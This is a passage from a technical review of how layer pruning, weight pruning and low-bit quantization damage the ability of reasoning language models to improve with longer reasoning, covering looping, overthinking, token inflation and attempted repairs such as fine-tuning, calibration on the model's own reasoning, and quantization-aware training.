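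Wang and colleagues also removed each layer of both models in turn and measured AIME accuracy. Removing almost any layer lowered accuracy, though with three seeds and 30 problems, small drops could be chance. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three general models in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, using GSM8K, a programming benchmark and a summarization benchmark. Removing certain single layers sharply lowered mathematics and code scores, while summaries stayed good in almost every case. But removing any one of several early layers of Qwen2.5-7B barely affected its GSM8K accuracy. Since s1.1-7B is a fine-tuned version of that model, the contrast suggests that solving AIME problems requires layers that are not needed for grade-school problems, though the fine-tuning could also have changed which layers matter.

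### Loops, variety and self-checking

Layer-pruned models often get stuck. In one AIME problem, s1.1-7B had to find the smallest prime whose square divides some number of the form n⁴ + 1. With one layer removed, it correctly found 17, then wrote that 17 divides 83521 − 17 over and over until it ran out of tokens.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of scaling to loops, less varied reasoning and less self-checking. They counted an output as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which measures how much each sentence overlaps with the others, so a higher score means less variety.

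| | s1.1-7B: share looping | s1.1-7B: Self-BLEU | Qwen3-8B: share looping | Qwen3-8B: Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.685 | 0.10 | 0.688 |
| ShortGPT, one layer | 0.83 | 0.894 | 0.40 | 0.805 |
| ShortGPT, two layers | 0.87 | 0.871 | 1.00 | 0.961 |
| Reverse-order, one layer | 0.97 | 0.521 | 0.53 | 0.601 |
| Reverse-order, two layers | 0.63 | 0.442 | 0.87 | 0.606 |
| LaCo, one layer | 0.77 | 0.812 | 0.03 | 0.586 |
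| LaCo, two layers | 1.00 | 0.936 | 0.10 | 0.674 |

Ten of the twelve pruned versions looped more often than the reference model. The two exceptions were the versions of Qwen3-8B pruned with LaCo, and at least one of them was still badly damaged. The version with two merged layers solved only 6.7% of AIME problems after the lightest fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues tried, which probably changed it very little. Something other than looping must have caused that loss.

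The evidence that pruning makes reasoning less varied is weaker. The paper describes pruned models as having higher Self-BLEU scores, but only six of the twelve do. Reverse-order removal lowered the score in all four cases, so the reasoning became more varied by this measure, but it still failed, and loops became far more common.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini count how often s1.1-7B checked its work, backtracked and set subgoals in its AIME solutions. Before pruning, the model averaged 2.2 checks, 2.1 backtracks and 5.0 subgoals per problem. In the pruned versions, checks fell to between 0 and 0.9, a much larger drop than the "modest" decline the paper describes. Fine-tuning on worked solutions then brought checks back to between 2.0 and 2.7 and backtracks to between 1.8 and 2.8. Only subgoals stayed clearly below the original count, at 3.0 to 4.1.

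The fine-tuned models check and backtrack about as often as the reference model but solve far fewer problems. Either the number of checks was never the main cause of the failures, or the checks no longer catch errors. The prime-number problem suggests the second. After fine-tuning, the pruned model stopped looping and worked through the small primes one at a time, but it settled on 11, which is wrong, and answered 5 instead of 110.

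### Lost arithmetic

A model may also loop because it can no longer do the next step. Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition and accuracy as they removed single layers, and found that one often changed without the other. When they removed the layers whose loss hurt Qwen and Llama most in mathematics and code, the text stayed largely fluent. When they removed layer 24 from Mistral-7B, the model stayed accurate but rambled on after giving a valid answer.

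Pruned models failed at basic calculation. One set up a word problem about egg-laying chickens correctly and then worked out 32 × 6 as 364. To test calculation without long output, Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer, which had to be a digit from 0 to 9. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama cut its accuracy substantially. Models from three families averaged 29% accuracy with a quarter of their layers removed.

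They also tested Minitron-Depth, a Llama with half its layers removed that scored within a point of the original on MMLU in von Rad and colleagues' comparison. The original Llama answered 58% of the sums correctly. Minitron-Depth answered 13%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, despite having been retrained on about 94 billion tokens.

These results weaken the idea that only long reasoning can reveal the damage. A test with one-token answers detected the damage easily because it measured the ability that was lost. With a test-time scaling curve, the evaluator doesn't need to guess that ability in advance, but running a few hundred sums takes almost no compute.

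### Attempts at repair

Changing the sampling temperature might stop the loops if sampling causes them. Wang and colleagues tried several temperatures with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, averaging the results over the three pruning methods. With one layer removed and 8,192 thinking tokens, accuracy was 36.3% at temperature 0, 48.1% at 0.7, 44.8% at 1.0, 22.6% at 1.5 and nearly zero at 2.0. With two layers removed, no temperature raised accuracy above 15%.

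Repetition penalties, which make a token less likely if the model has already used it, did worse. A strong repetition penalty cut accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2% with one layer removed, and even a light frequency penalty, which grows with each use of the token, cut it from 43.3% to 15.6%. The paper presents this as a sign of deep damage, but it gives no results for the unpruned model under the same penalties. A mathematical solution has to repeat its numbers and symbols, so these penalties could harm the unpruned model too.

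Fine-tuning is the stronger test of whether test-time scaling can be restored. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 worked solutions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then retrained all the weights on 1,000 or 10,000 solutions. Retraining all the weights on 10,000 solutions worked best, especially where two or three layers were missing, but the models stayed well short of the reference curve, and the gap grew with the thinking budget. They conclude that fine-tuning on this scale does not restore test-time scaling, but leave open whether much larger retraining could.

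One set of results in the paper doesn't fit that conclusion. After reverse-order removal of two layers and LoRA on 1,000 examples, Qwen3-8B reached 56.7% on AIME and 93.4% on MATH-500. Monjur and colleagues measured 57.8% on AIME for the unpruned model, and their lightly pruned versions scored about 95% on MATH-500. The AIME figure could be luck, because it comes from the best of five learning rates, picked on the same 30 problems, and the other four gave between 20.0% and 46.7%. Luck is a much less likely explanation for 93.4% on 500 problems. Single scores can't show that scaling returned, but for this pruning method a small repair seems to have restored much of the model's accuracy. The same table lists identical MATH-500 scores for two different models, so at least one of its rows is wrong.

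Shrestha and colleagues found a similar limit with heavier pruning. They removed a quarter of the layers and then trained each pruned model on answers that its own unpruned version had written. The pruned Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests and 63% on tasks that require writing out an answer. Next they made the repair as easy as they could by retraining all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems:

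| Model | GSM8K before pruning, % | After pruning, % | After retraining, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | – | 11.3 |

Shrestha and colleagues also added reinforcement learning to their main repair, but this led to little further recovery. They claim only that recovery is out of reach for someone with one 80-gigabyte GPU and no access to the original training data. Many people who prune open models are in that position.

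### Removing individual weights

Removing a whole layer removes important weights along with unimportant ones. Monjur and colleagues tested whether setting individual weights to zero also harms test-time scaling. They chose the weights in two ways. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products, so it can keep a small weight that acts on large inputs.

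Removing two whole layers from Qwen3-8B hurt it far more than removing the same number of weights with Wanda. With 5.5% of the weights removed by Wanda, the model's GPQA-Diamond curve still rose from 45.0% to 61.9%. Removing the same share as whole layers gave the nearly flat curve in the table above. On AIME at 8,192 tokens, the model scored 61.0% with Wanda and 13.3% with the layers removed. Even when Wanda removed 20% of the weights, the model scored 59.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 56.7% on AIME, both within about a point of the reference model.

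Monjur and colleagues say that pruned models often beat the original. The largest gains come on AIME at small budgets. With 512 thinking tokens, the model with 20% of its weights pruned by Wanda scored 62.2%, compared with 43.3% for the original. But the same pruned model scored 50.0% with 4,096 tokens and 56.7% with 8,192, so it did no better with more thinking. That may be chance, or the pruned model may write more of its reasoning after the thinking section ends. They cite earlier findings that sparse networks can outperform full ones, but several of those involved training the sparse network, which Monjur and colleagues did not do.

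The most informative case is the one where this kind of pruning failed. When Monjur and colleagues removed 20% of s1.1-7B by magnitude, taking the same share from every layer, its MATH-500 curve levelled off early:

| s1.1-7B with 20% of weights removed, % correct on MATH-500 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, same share from each layer | 64.2 | 70.8 | 74.9 | 77.1 | 81.1 |
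| Magnitude, same share from each layer | 56.7 | 61.3 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| Magnitude, shares set by layer importance | 63.8 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

According to the paper, the Wanda version stays close to the unpruned model on this benchmark, so the first row can serve as the reference curve. The magnitude version scores 7.5 points below the Wanda version at 512 tokens and 17.5 points below it at 8,192, the same pattern as in Qwen3-8B with two layers removed. In the last row, LayerIF estimated how much each layer contributes to reasoning and removed fewer weights from the layers that contribute most. This avoided nearly all the damage. Pruning individual weights can therefore also ruin test-time scaling if it removes the wrong ones.

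A third model also fits the paper's conclusion less well than the paper's text suggests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Before pruning, its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 35.0% at 512 tokens to 47.0% at 8,192. With 20% of its weights removed, it rose from 37.0% to 41.0% under Wanda and from 36.0% to 43.0% under magnitude pruning. Both pruned versions scored slightly better than the unpruned model at 512 tokens and worse at 8,192. A hidden capability loss would produce this pattern, although the differences are small for a test of 198 questions.

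### What counts as equally severe pruning?

Matching the number of removed weights, as Monjur and colleagues did, is a fair way to measure how much performance is lost per weight, but it doesn't match the gain in speed. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From LLMs to LRMs* that graphics processors typically need more than 90% of the weights to be zero before they run faster, while removing a layer saves time on every token. A model that has lost 20% of its weights to Wanda may perform perfectly and still run no faster.

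The comparison by Monjur and colleagues also does not match the models on the damage a short benchmark would register, which matters most for using test-time scaling as a detector. The useful comparison would be between a layer-pruned model and a weight-pruned model that have lost the same amount on MMLU. If the layer-pruned model still had the flatter curve, then removing layers would be especially harmful to long reasoning. Monjur and colleagues tested only reasoning benchmarks, so we cannot make this comparison from their results. Removing 5% or even 20% of the weights with Wanda may be mild damage by any measure. When Von Rad and colleagues removed half of the weights, reasoning suffered much more than knowledge, as it does when layers are removed.

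Ding and colleagues compared removing whole layers with narrowing every layer by taking out attention heads or part of its width. They used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length. Removing layers did less harm on multiple-choice tests. With 20% of the model gone, the best layer-removal method averaged 69.0% and the best narrowing method 66.7%, compared with 74.2% for the intact model. On reasoning tasks, narrowing did less harm.

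Methods that choose which parts of the model to skip for each token followed the same pattern. The best of them, SkipGPT, averaged 72.1% on the multiple-choice tests while skipping 40% of the computation, but these methods did worse than fixed pruning on long reasoning. Engineers who choose a pruning method by its multiple-choice scores would therefore tend to get one that is worse for reasoning. This evidence is indirect, because Ding and colleagues ran the multiple-choice tests only on the instruction-following model and the reasoning tests only on the reasoning model.

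### Models that do not stop

Removing more than 20% of a model's individual weights does clear harm. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, removed 10% to 70% of the weights from six reasoning models and found that many failures were attempts that never finished. With 50% of its weights removed, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to finish 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems it had solved before pruning, at a cap of 16,384 tokens, and got 4.5% wrong. With 60% removed, it failed to finish 16.8% but got only 5.4% wrong.

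On AIME 2025, raising the token cap to 65,536 cut the half-pruned model's share of unfinished attempts from 42.5% to 12.5% but barely changed its accuracy. The higher cap produced at most three more correct solutions in any setting, so truncation alone cannot explain the accuracy lost to pruning.

With 60% of the weights removed, 41% of the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished MATH-500 attempts had already reached the right answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens. The model then rechecked and repeated itself for another 14,000 tokens. It could still recognise a finished solution, though. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the reference model's reasoning up to the marker that ends the thinking section, it assigned that marker a probability above 90%. With 70% of the weights removed, this probability fell to about 4%.

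Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the loss is a failure to stop and not a failure to reason. Their own remedies suggest that this part is fairly small. If stopping were the main problem, forcing an answer should bring back most of the lost accuracy. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 60% of its weights gone, these were the averages over MATH-500, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench:

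| Version | Mean accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 71.9 |
| Pruned | 44.0 |
| Pruned, with repeated word sequences blocked | 43.5 |
| Pruned, with an answer forced after a set number of tokens | 45.7 |
| Pruned, with its internal activations steered towards finishing | 47.1 |

The best remedy recovers about 3 of the 28 lost points. Blocking repeats raised the share of finished AIME attempts from 39% to 70%, but accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.0%. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their layer-pruned models, where fine-tuning ended the loops but left most of the errors.

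The high accuracy of finished attempts also doesn't show that a pruned model can still reason through hard problems, because pruned models probably finish the easier ones more often. Training the remaining weights helped more than any stopping rule. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 37.6% to 51.8%, though the reference model scored 73.2%. Nguyen and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that heavy pruning destroys some abilities outright.

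### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

Von Rad and colleagues found that a pruned model's reasoning depends partly on the sample text that engineers use to choose which weights to keep. SparseGPT, a widely used pruning method, works through the model one layer at a time. For a layer with weight matrix W, it looks for a matrix Ŵ with the required number of zeros that minimizes ‖WX − ŴX‖², where X holds the inputs that reach the layer while the model reads the sample text. The pruned layer then behaves like the original on inputs similar to X but may behave quite differently on others.

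A reasoning model spends most of its time reading its own chain of thought, which looks nothing like the usual web text. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, therefore had the unpruned model solve a set of mathematics problems and added up to 8,192 tokens of its reasoning on each one to the sample. Nothing else about the pruning changed, and there was no retraining. They compared this with web text and with the problems alone, using a million tokens each time. These are the results for two DeepSeek models with half of their weights removed:

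| Model and sample text | MATH-500, % correct | Time to run the test, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, reference | 93.6 | 23.3 |
| 7B, web text | 74.4 | 135.0 |
| 7B, problems only | 81.2 | 115.6 |
| 7B, problems and reasoning | 90.0 | 35.3 |
| 1.5B, reference | 83.2 | 22.6 |
| 1.5B, web text | 35.6 | 156.5 |
| 1.5B, problems only | 49.6 | 154.8 |
| 1.5B, problems and reasoning | 66.4 | 56.7 |

Pruning with the model's own reasoning as sample text, instead of web text, recovered more than 80% of the larger model's loss and about 65% of the smaller one's. The models pruned with web text took up to seven times as long as the originals because they wrote so many more tokens, which defeats the purpose of pruning. Using the model's own reasoning also eliminated most of that extra time.

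Matching the text to the model also helps with other kinds of pruning. Ding and colleagues removed 20% of their reasoning model, either by dropping whole layers or by narrowing them, and retrained it briefly. They got the best GSM8K results when both the sample text and the retraining text came from the data that had taught the model to reason. With general text, the model scored close to zero on the harder tasks. Wang and colleagues used books as the sample text when choosing which layers to remove with ShortGPT, so their results may overstate the harm of removing layers chosen with more suitable text.

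The recovery on MATH-500 does not carry over fully to harder tests. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method of Lucas and colleagues to the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the share of weights removed rose from 10% to 50%, its AIME 2025 score fell from 35.8% to 24.2% and its LiveCodeBench score from 56.3% to 32.6%. The share of attempts that finished fell from 79% to 33% on AIME and from 85% to 37% on LiveCodeBench. The token cap was half the one Lucas and colleagues used, which may explain some of the unfinished attempts. Even so, the model lost far more on these problems, which take longer to solve, than the less than four points it lost on MATH-500.

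## What does longer reasoning reveal about models stored at lower precision?

When the weights of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, were stored with 3 bits each instead of 16, its score on AIME problems fell from 73% to 58%, while its GSM8K score fell by less than half a point. Longer reasoning also reveals damage that an accuracy score doesn't show. A model stored at lower precision may still solve a problem but write much more before answering, or it may reach the right answer and then abandon it.

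### How quantization works

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values. There are 16 at 4 bits, 8 at 3 bits and 4 at 2 bits. Engineers usually give each group of 128 weights its own evenly spaced values, with a step of (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1) for b bits. If the weights in a group run from −0.3 to 0.3, the step is 0.04 at 4 bits, about 0.086 at 3 bits and 0.2 at 2 bits. Rounding moves a weight by up to half a step, so each bit removed more than doubles the largest possible error.

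The two most common methods use sample text to reduce the harm from rounding. GPTQ processes one layer at a time, rounding some weights and adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for the error. AWQ identifies weights that act on large inputs, multiplies them by a factor before rounding, and divides their inputs by the same factor. This scaling doesn't change the layer's output by itself, but it reduces the effect of rounding error on those weights.

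Both methods leave the activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, at 16 bits. Other methods, such as FlatQuant, also round the activations and the KV cache. Researchers write W4A4KV4 for 4-bit weights, activations and cache, and W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. The reference model normally uses a 16-bit format called BF16.

### Accuracy by number of bits

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad study of quantized reasoning models. It tested QwQ-32B and six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. With weights, activations and cache all stored at 8 bits, the best method lowered average accuracy by less than one point. When only the weights were quantized, to 4 bits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.4 points and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-based model lost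 0.8. At 3 bits, the smaller model lost more than 10 points and the larger one about 3.

The average hides large differences between benchmarks. These are the results for QwQ-32B, as percentages of correct answers, with AIME problems from four years combined:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit reference | 96.3 | 96.0 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 73.3 |
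| 4-bit weights, AWQ | 95.7 | 95.8 | 64.1 | 57.5 | 69.2 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 95.9 | 95.6 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 58.3 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 95.5 | 96.4 | 61.1 | 53.7 | 72.5 |
| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 95.5 | 96.2 | 63.1 | 59.3 | 71.7 |

Every version would pass a test based on GSM8K or MATH-500, although both require written reasoning. QwQ-32B solves nearly all of their problems, so it can lose some ability before its score falls. The table does not show whether length or difficulty exposes the damage, because the AIME problems are both longer and harder. When Han and colleagues sorted GSM8K problems by number of steps, the gap did not clearly widen as the number of steps increased.

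At 3 bits, AWQ lowered the model's AIME score by 15 points, while GPTQ lowered it by less than one. Liu and colleagues used the model's own mathematical reasoning as sample text for GPTQ and general text for AWQ, which may explain part of the difference. But in a later study that used much the same GPTQ recipe on the same model, its AIME score fell from 76.7% to 64.4%. A single AIME run for each version is too little evidence to rank the methods.

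The same uncertainty affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that quantization harms models trained by reinforcement learning more than models trained on another model's reasoning. With AWQ at 3 bits, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME and the DeepSeek model of the same size lost 10. But QwQ-32B lost less than the DeepSeek model with GPTQ (0.8 points compared with 4.2) and at W4A4KV4.

Liu and colleagues then used budget forcing to vary how long the models reasoned. On MATH-500, the 3-bit and 4-bit models improved with longer reasoning, but generally more slowly than the 16-bit models, which is a mild form of the flat slope. Liu and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate as the model generates more text. The "Wait" that budget forcing adds might also contribute, because some quantized models already reconsider too many correct answers.

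### Right answers that models abandon

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, by Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, examined what quantized models write when they fail. The worst case was the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 3-bit AWQ weights. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while the average length of its reasoning grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

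The researchers sorted this model's wrong answers by cause. They labelled some by hand and had GPT-5 label the rest, after adjusting its instructions until its labels matched the human ones more than 95% of the time. They called an error "overthinking" if the model reached the correct solution at some point but did not give it as the final answer. For example, one problem was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2. The 3-bit model reached the correct answer, 255, but its reasoning then turned to whether "eight-digit" meant something else, and it never finished.

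| Version of the 1.5B model | MATH-500, % correct | Mean reasoning tokens | Wrong answers out of 500 | Of these, overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit reference | 85.6 | 5,156 | 72 | 19 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6 | 6,813 | 142 | 39 |
| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 66.4 | 8,041 | 168 | 64 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0 | 23,444 | 265 | 139 |

The 3-bit AWQ model made 193 more errors than the reference model, and overthinking accounts for 120 of the increase, or 62%. The share is 47% for FlatQuant and 29% for GPTQ. Part of the loss therefore comes from failing to stop rather than failing to solve the problem, though these shares probably overstate that part. A model that writes 23,000 tokens can propose many answers, and some will be right by luck, but if it cannot tell which one is right, it has not really solved the problem.

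Larger models often lost accuracy without much increase in reasoning length. Averaged over five benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama lost 14.5 points with 3-bit AWQ weights, but its reasoning grew by only 5%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based model lost 5 points with 3-bit GPTQ weights, and its reasoning became slightly shorter. Across all 28 combinations of model and method, bigger losses tended to go with longer reasoning (rank correlation −0.73), but an evaluator who checked only length would have missed both losses.

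Lotfi and colleagues gave the 16-bit and 3-bit AWQ models the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at every position to find where they diverge. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the 16-bit model's probability and q is the 3-bit model's. It is zero when the models agree exactly. For each token, they then averaged the divergence over the positions where the 3-bit model had chosen that token.

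Hesitation words such as "Wait" differed most between the two models, and calculations differed least. The 3-bit model also wrote a higher proportion of tokens from the high-divergence group, with 1.15 for every token from the low-divergence group, compared with 0.57 for the reference model.

The divergence also closely followed the reference model's own uncertainty about the next token (rank correlation 0.92). Part of this correlation follows from how KL divergence is calculated. Suppose quantization multiplies the odds of one token against another by 1.5. If the two started at 50% each, the KL divergence is 0.020, but if they started at 99% and 1%, it is only 0.0007. Even a uniform disturbance would therefore produce the largest divergence where the model is undecided, which is where reasoning models tend to write hesitation words. So the comparison does not establish that quantization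 affects hesitation in particular.

A second experiment changed the hesitation words directly. At each step, Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 hand-picked words. A penalty of 1 divides the odds of each such word against any unpenalized token by about 2.7. They tried eight penalties from 0.5 to 4 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran the same test with three other lists of 50 tokens as controls. These are the averages over six quantized versions and five benchmarks:

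| Tokens penalized | Reasoning length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked hesitation words | 12–23% shorter | Same or slightly higher |
| Highest KL divergence | Shorter at low penalties | Lower at high penalties |
| Random | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Lowest KL divergence | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5 points lower |

Making the hesitation words more likely instead lengthened reasoning by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. With 3-bit AWQ weights, penalizing these words raised MATH-500 accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2% and cut overthinking errors from 139 to 58.

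That recovers 14 of the 39 points lost, but Lotfi and colleagues picked the best penalty for each version from its results on the test problems. The penalty also helps 16-bit models, so it is fairer to compare both models with their best penalties. The gap in average accuracy then narrows from 19.5 points to 15.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 3-bit AWQ weights, and from 11.6 to 9.1 for the Llama-based model with 3-bit GPTQ weights. In the other twelve heavily quantized versions, the gap stays about the same or widens, growing from 4.0 points to 6.7 for the 14-billion-parameter model with 3-bit AWQ weights. Hesitation therefore explains a good part of the damage in the smallest model under the harshest method, but little of it in most of the others.

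### Token inflation

A quantized model can also need more reasoning for problems it still solves. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measure this as

token inflation = (mean tokens, quantized − mean tokens, reference) / mean tokens, reference × 100%

The formula counts only the reasoning, not the final answer. They calculated it for each of six reasoning benchmarks and took the plain average. Two of the benchmarks were BBH, a mixed set of multi-step reasoning tasks, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. In many cases accuracy held steady or even rose while the reasoning grew:

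| Model and method | Benchmark | Accuracy, %: reference → quantized | Mean tokens: reference → quantized | Token inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit GPTQ | BBH | 87 → 87 | 2,674 → 3,417 | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit AWQ | MBPP | 92 → 94 | 4,692 → 6,400 | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit ParoQuant | MBPP | 92 → 91 | 4,692 → 7,918 | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit plain rounding | MBPP | 89 → 93 | 3,330 → 5,809 | 74.4% |

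Most 4-bit versions lengthened their output much less than this. Plain rounding to 4 bits adds over 40% on average, but the other 4-bit methods add between 4% and 14%. At 3 bits, the average increases range from 19% to 60% for Qwen3-30B and from 24% to 292% for Qwen3-4B. The largest increases accompany serious failures. Qwen3-4B with 3-bit AWQ weights wrote almost four times as much as the reference model on average, and its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 45.7%. Runaway attempts probably dominate that average, so it does not measure how much text the model needs to reach a correct answer.

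Even a moderate increase in the number of tokens a model writes can cancel the speed gained from lower precision. With 4-bit weights, the processor reads less from memory for each token, and Lian and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second. Yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to run BBH at 4 bits and 285 seconds at full precision. At those speeds, the 4-bit model must have written roughly 23% to 43% more tokens, which is consistent with the increase they found for GPTQ on BBH.

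In a test where models used software tools over several turns, Qwen3-4B also wrote 13% more reasoning with 4-bit GPTQ weights, while its accuracy fell from 52.1% to 50.9% and its average number of tool calls rose only from 7.6 to 7.9. On MBPP, the 3-bit GPTQ versions usually wrote more steps than the reference models, and a larger share of their steps nearly repeated the meaning of another step in the same solution.

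Small increases in reasoning length are hard to measure because the length also varies from run to run. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B three times on each of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Lossy quantization lengthened the reasoning by 2% to 3%, while repeated runs of the same problem varied by about 19%. The increase was still statistically significant because the comparison was paired and covered so many problems. Lian and colleagues used at most 100 problems per benchmark and ran each once. If their reasoning lengths vary as much, the standard error on a benchmark of 100 problems is about 2.7 percentage points, so an increase below about 5% could be due to chance.

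Asking a model stored at lower precision to reason more briefly can make it less accurate. When Lian and colleagues told the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B not to restate things, it wrote 30% fewer tokens on MBPP, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Penalizing every repeated token also shortened the reasoning, but often clearly reduced accuracy.

### Calibration and training

The choice of sample text made a much larger difference. With Wikipedia text, the 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B averaged 28% accuracy and 30,000 reasoning tokens. With the 16-bit model's own mathematical reasoning, it averaged 65% and 12,000 tokens. Lucas and colleagues found the same kind of improvement for pruning.

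Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training so that they can adapt. Lian and colleagues tested one such method, DiscQuant, which reached 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens, while the reference model scored 73% with 8,500. Compared with the best sample text, DiscQuant cut token inflation from about 41% to 12% but raised accuracy by only three points, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss most of its benefit.

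The training target also matters. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) recommends knowledge distillation, which trains the quantized model to match the probabilities of a stronger model, usually its own full-precision version. But in *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that models trained this way at 2 or 3 bits often fail to finish within a token budget that is enough for the original model.

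Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the training text. The quantized model is trained on solutions from another source, but in use it has to continue from its own text, which diverges further from the training text as the solution gets longer. They therefore trained Qwen3 models on the models' own output. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the best average over nine benchmarks, with the largest gains on tasks that need long reasoning.

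### Two-bit models

At 2 bits, many attempts break down completely. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, quantized two Qwen3 models with GPTQ and followed each attempt, or trace, from start to finish. Besides accuracy and length, they recorded:

- the loop rate, the share of traces that keep repeating the same run of tokens
- the time to first answer, the position of the first answer that the grading software can read
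- the closed rate, the share of traces in which the model ends its thinking section
- the share of traces that reach the limit of 32,000 tokens

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B: 16-bit, % correct | 2-bit, % correct | 2-bit, % closed | Qwen3-8B: 16-bit, % correct | 2-bit, % correct | 2-bit, % closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.8 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 52.7 | 27.1 |
| WinoGrande | 88.5 | 77.5 | 98.0 | 81.3 | 52.4 | 32.0 |
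| MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 84.2 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.2 | 42.9 | 80.8 | 59.1 | 17.2 | 31.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 66.7 | – | – | – |

WinoGrande is a common-sense test with two options per question, so the smaller model's 52.4% is close to guessing. The larger model lost 11 points on WinoGrande, compared with 2.5 points on GSM8K. It finished 98% of its reasoning traces on WinoGrande, so endless reasoning cannot explain the loss. The gap between the two losses also shows that a test with short answers can detect damage that a test with worked solutions misses.

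Across 17 pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy fell most where loops increased most (correlation −0.85) and where the closed rate dropped most (0.73). It also fell most where the time to first answer increased least or decreased (0.70), but this result is harder to interpret. Damaged models may give an answer early and then continue reasoning. The average may also exclude traces without any answer, which would leave mostly easy problems.

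Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish path-finding failures, in which the model starts looping before it has given any readable answer, from commitment failures, in which it starts looping afterwards. Both became more common at 2 bits. But a readable answer may be wrong, so a commitment failure does not always mean that the model had solved the problem.

They also ran Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the 16-bit model became more accurate, but the 2-bit model's accuracy hardly changed. The 2-bit model's reasoning also grew much longer, and a larger share of each trace came after its first answer. The flat slope is much clearer here than at 3 or 4 bits. A test with a short limit would not have shown the widening gap or most of the extra length.

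If a 2-bit model mainly struggles to find and follow an approach, a good plan should help. Alimaskina and colleagues had the 16-bit model write a short outline for the 2-bit model to follow. This raised the 2-bit Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 80.6% but left its accuracy on AIME at 16.7%. The 2-bit model can evidently carry out many solutions that it fails to find or finish alone, although some outlines may have contained the hardest part.

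Their other remedy stops the model when it starts to loop. If the model has already given an answer, the system returns it; otherwise, the 16-bit model starts the problem again. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. That result is weak evidence of what the 2-bit model can do, because in the worst-damaged cases most of the improvement came from the 16-bit model.

The 2-bit Qwen3-32B looped less often at a higher sampling temperature, in 18.0% of attempts at 0.6 compared with 28.8% at 0. Lian and colleagues ran all their tests at 0, so their largest inflation figures may be higher than users would see at ordinary settings.

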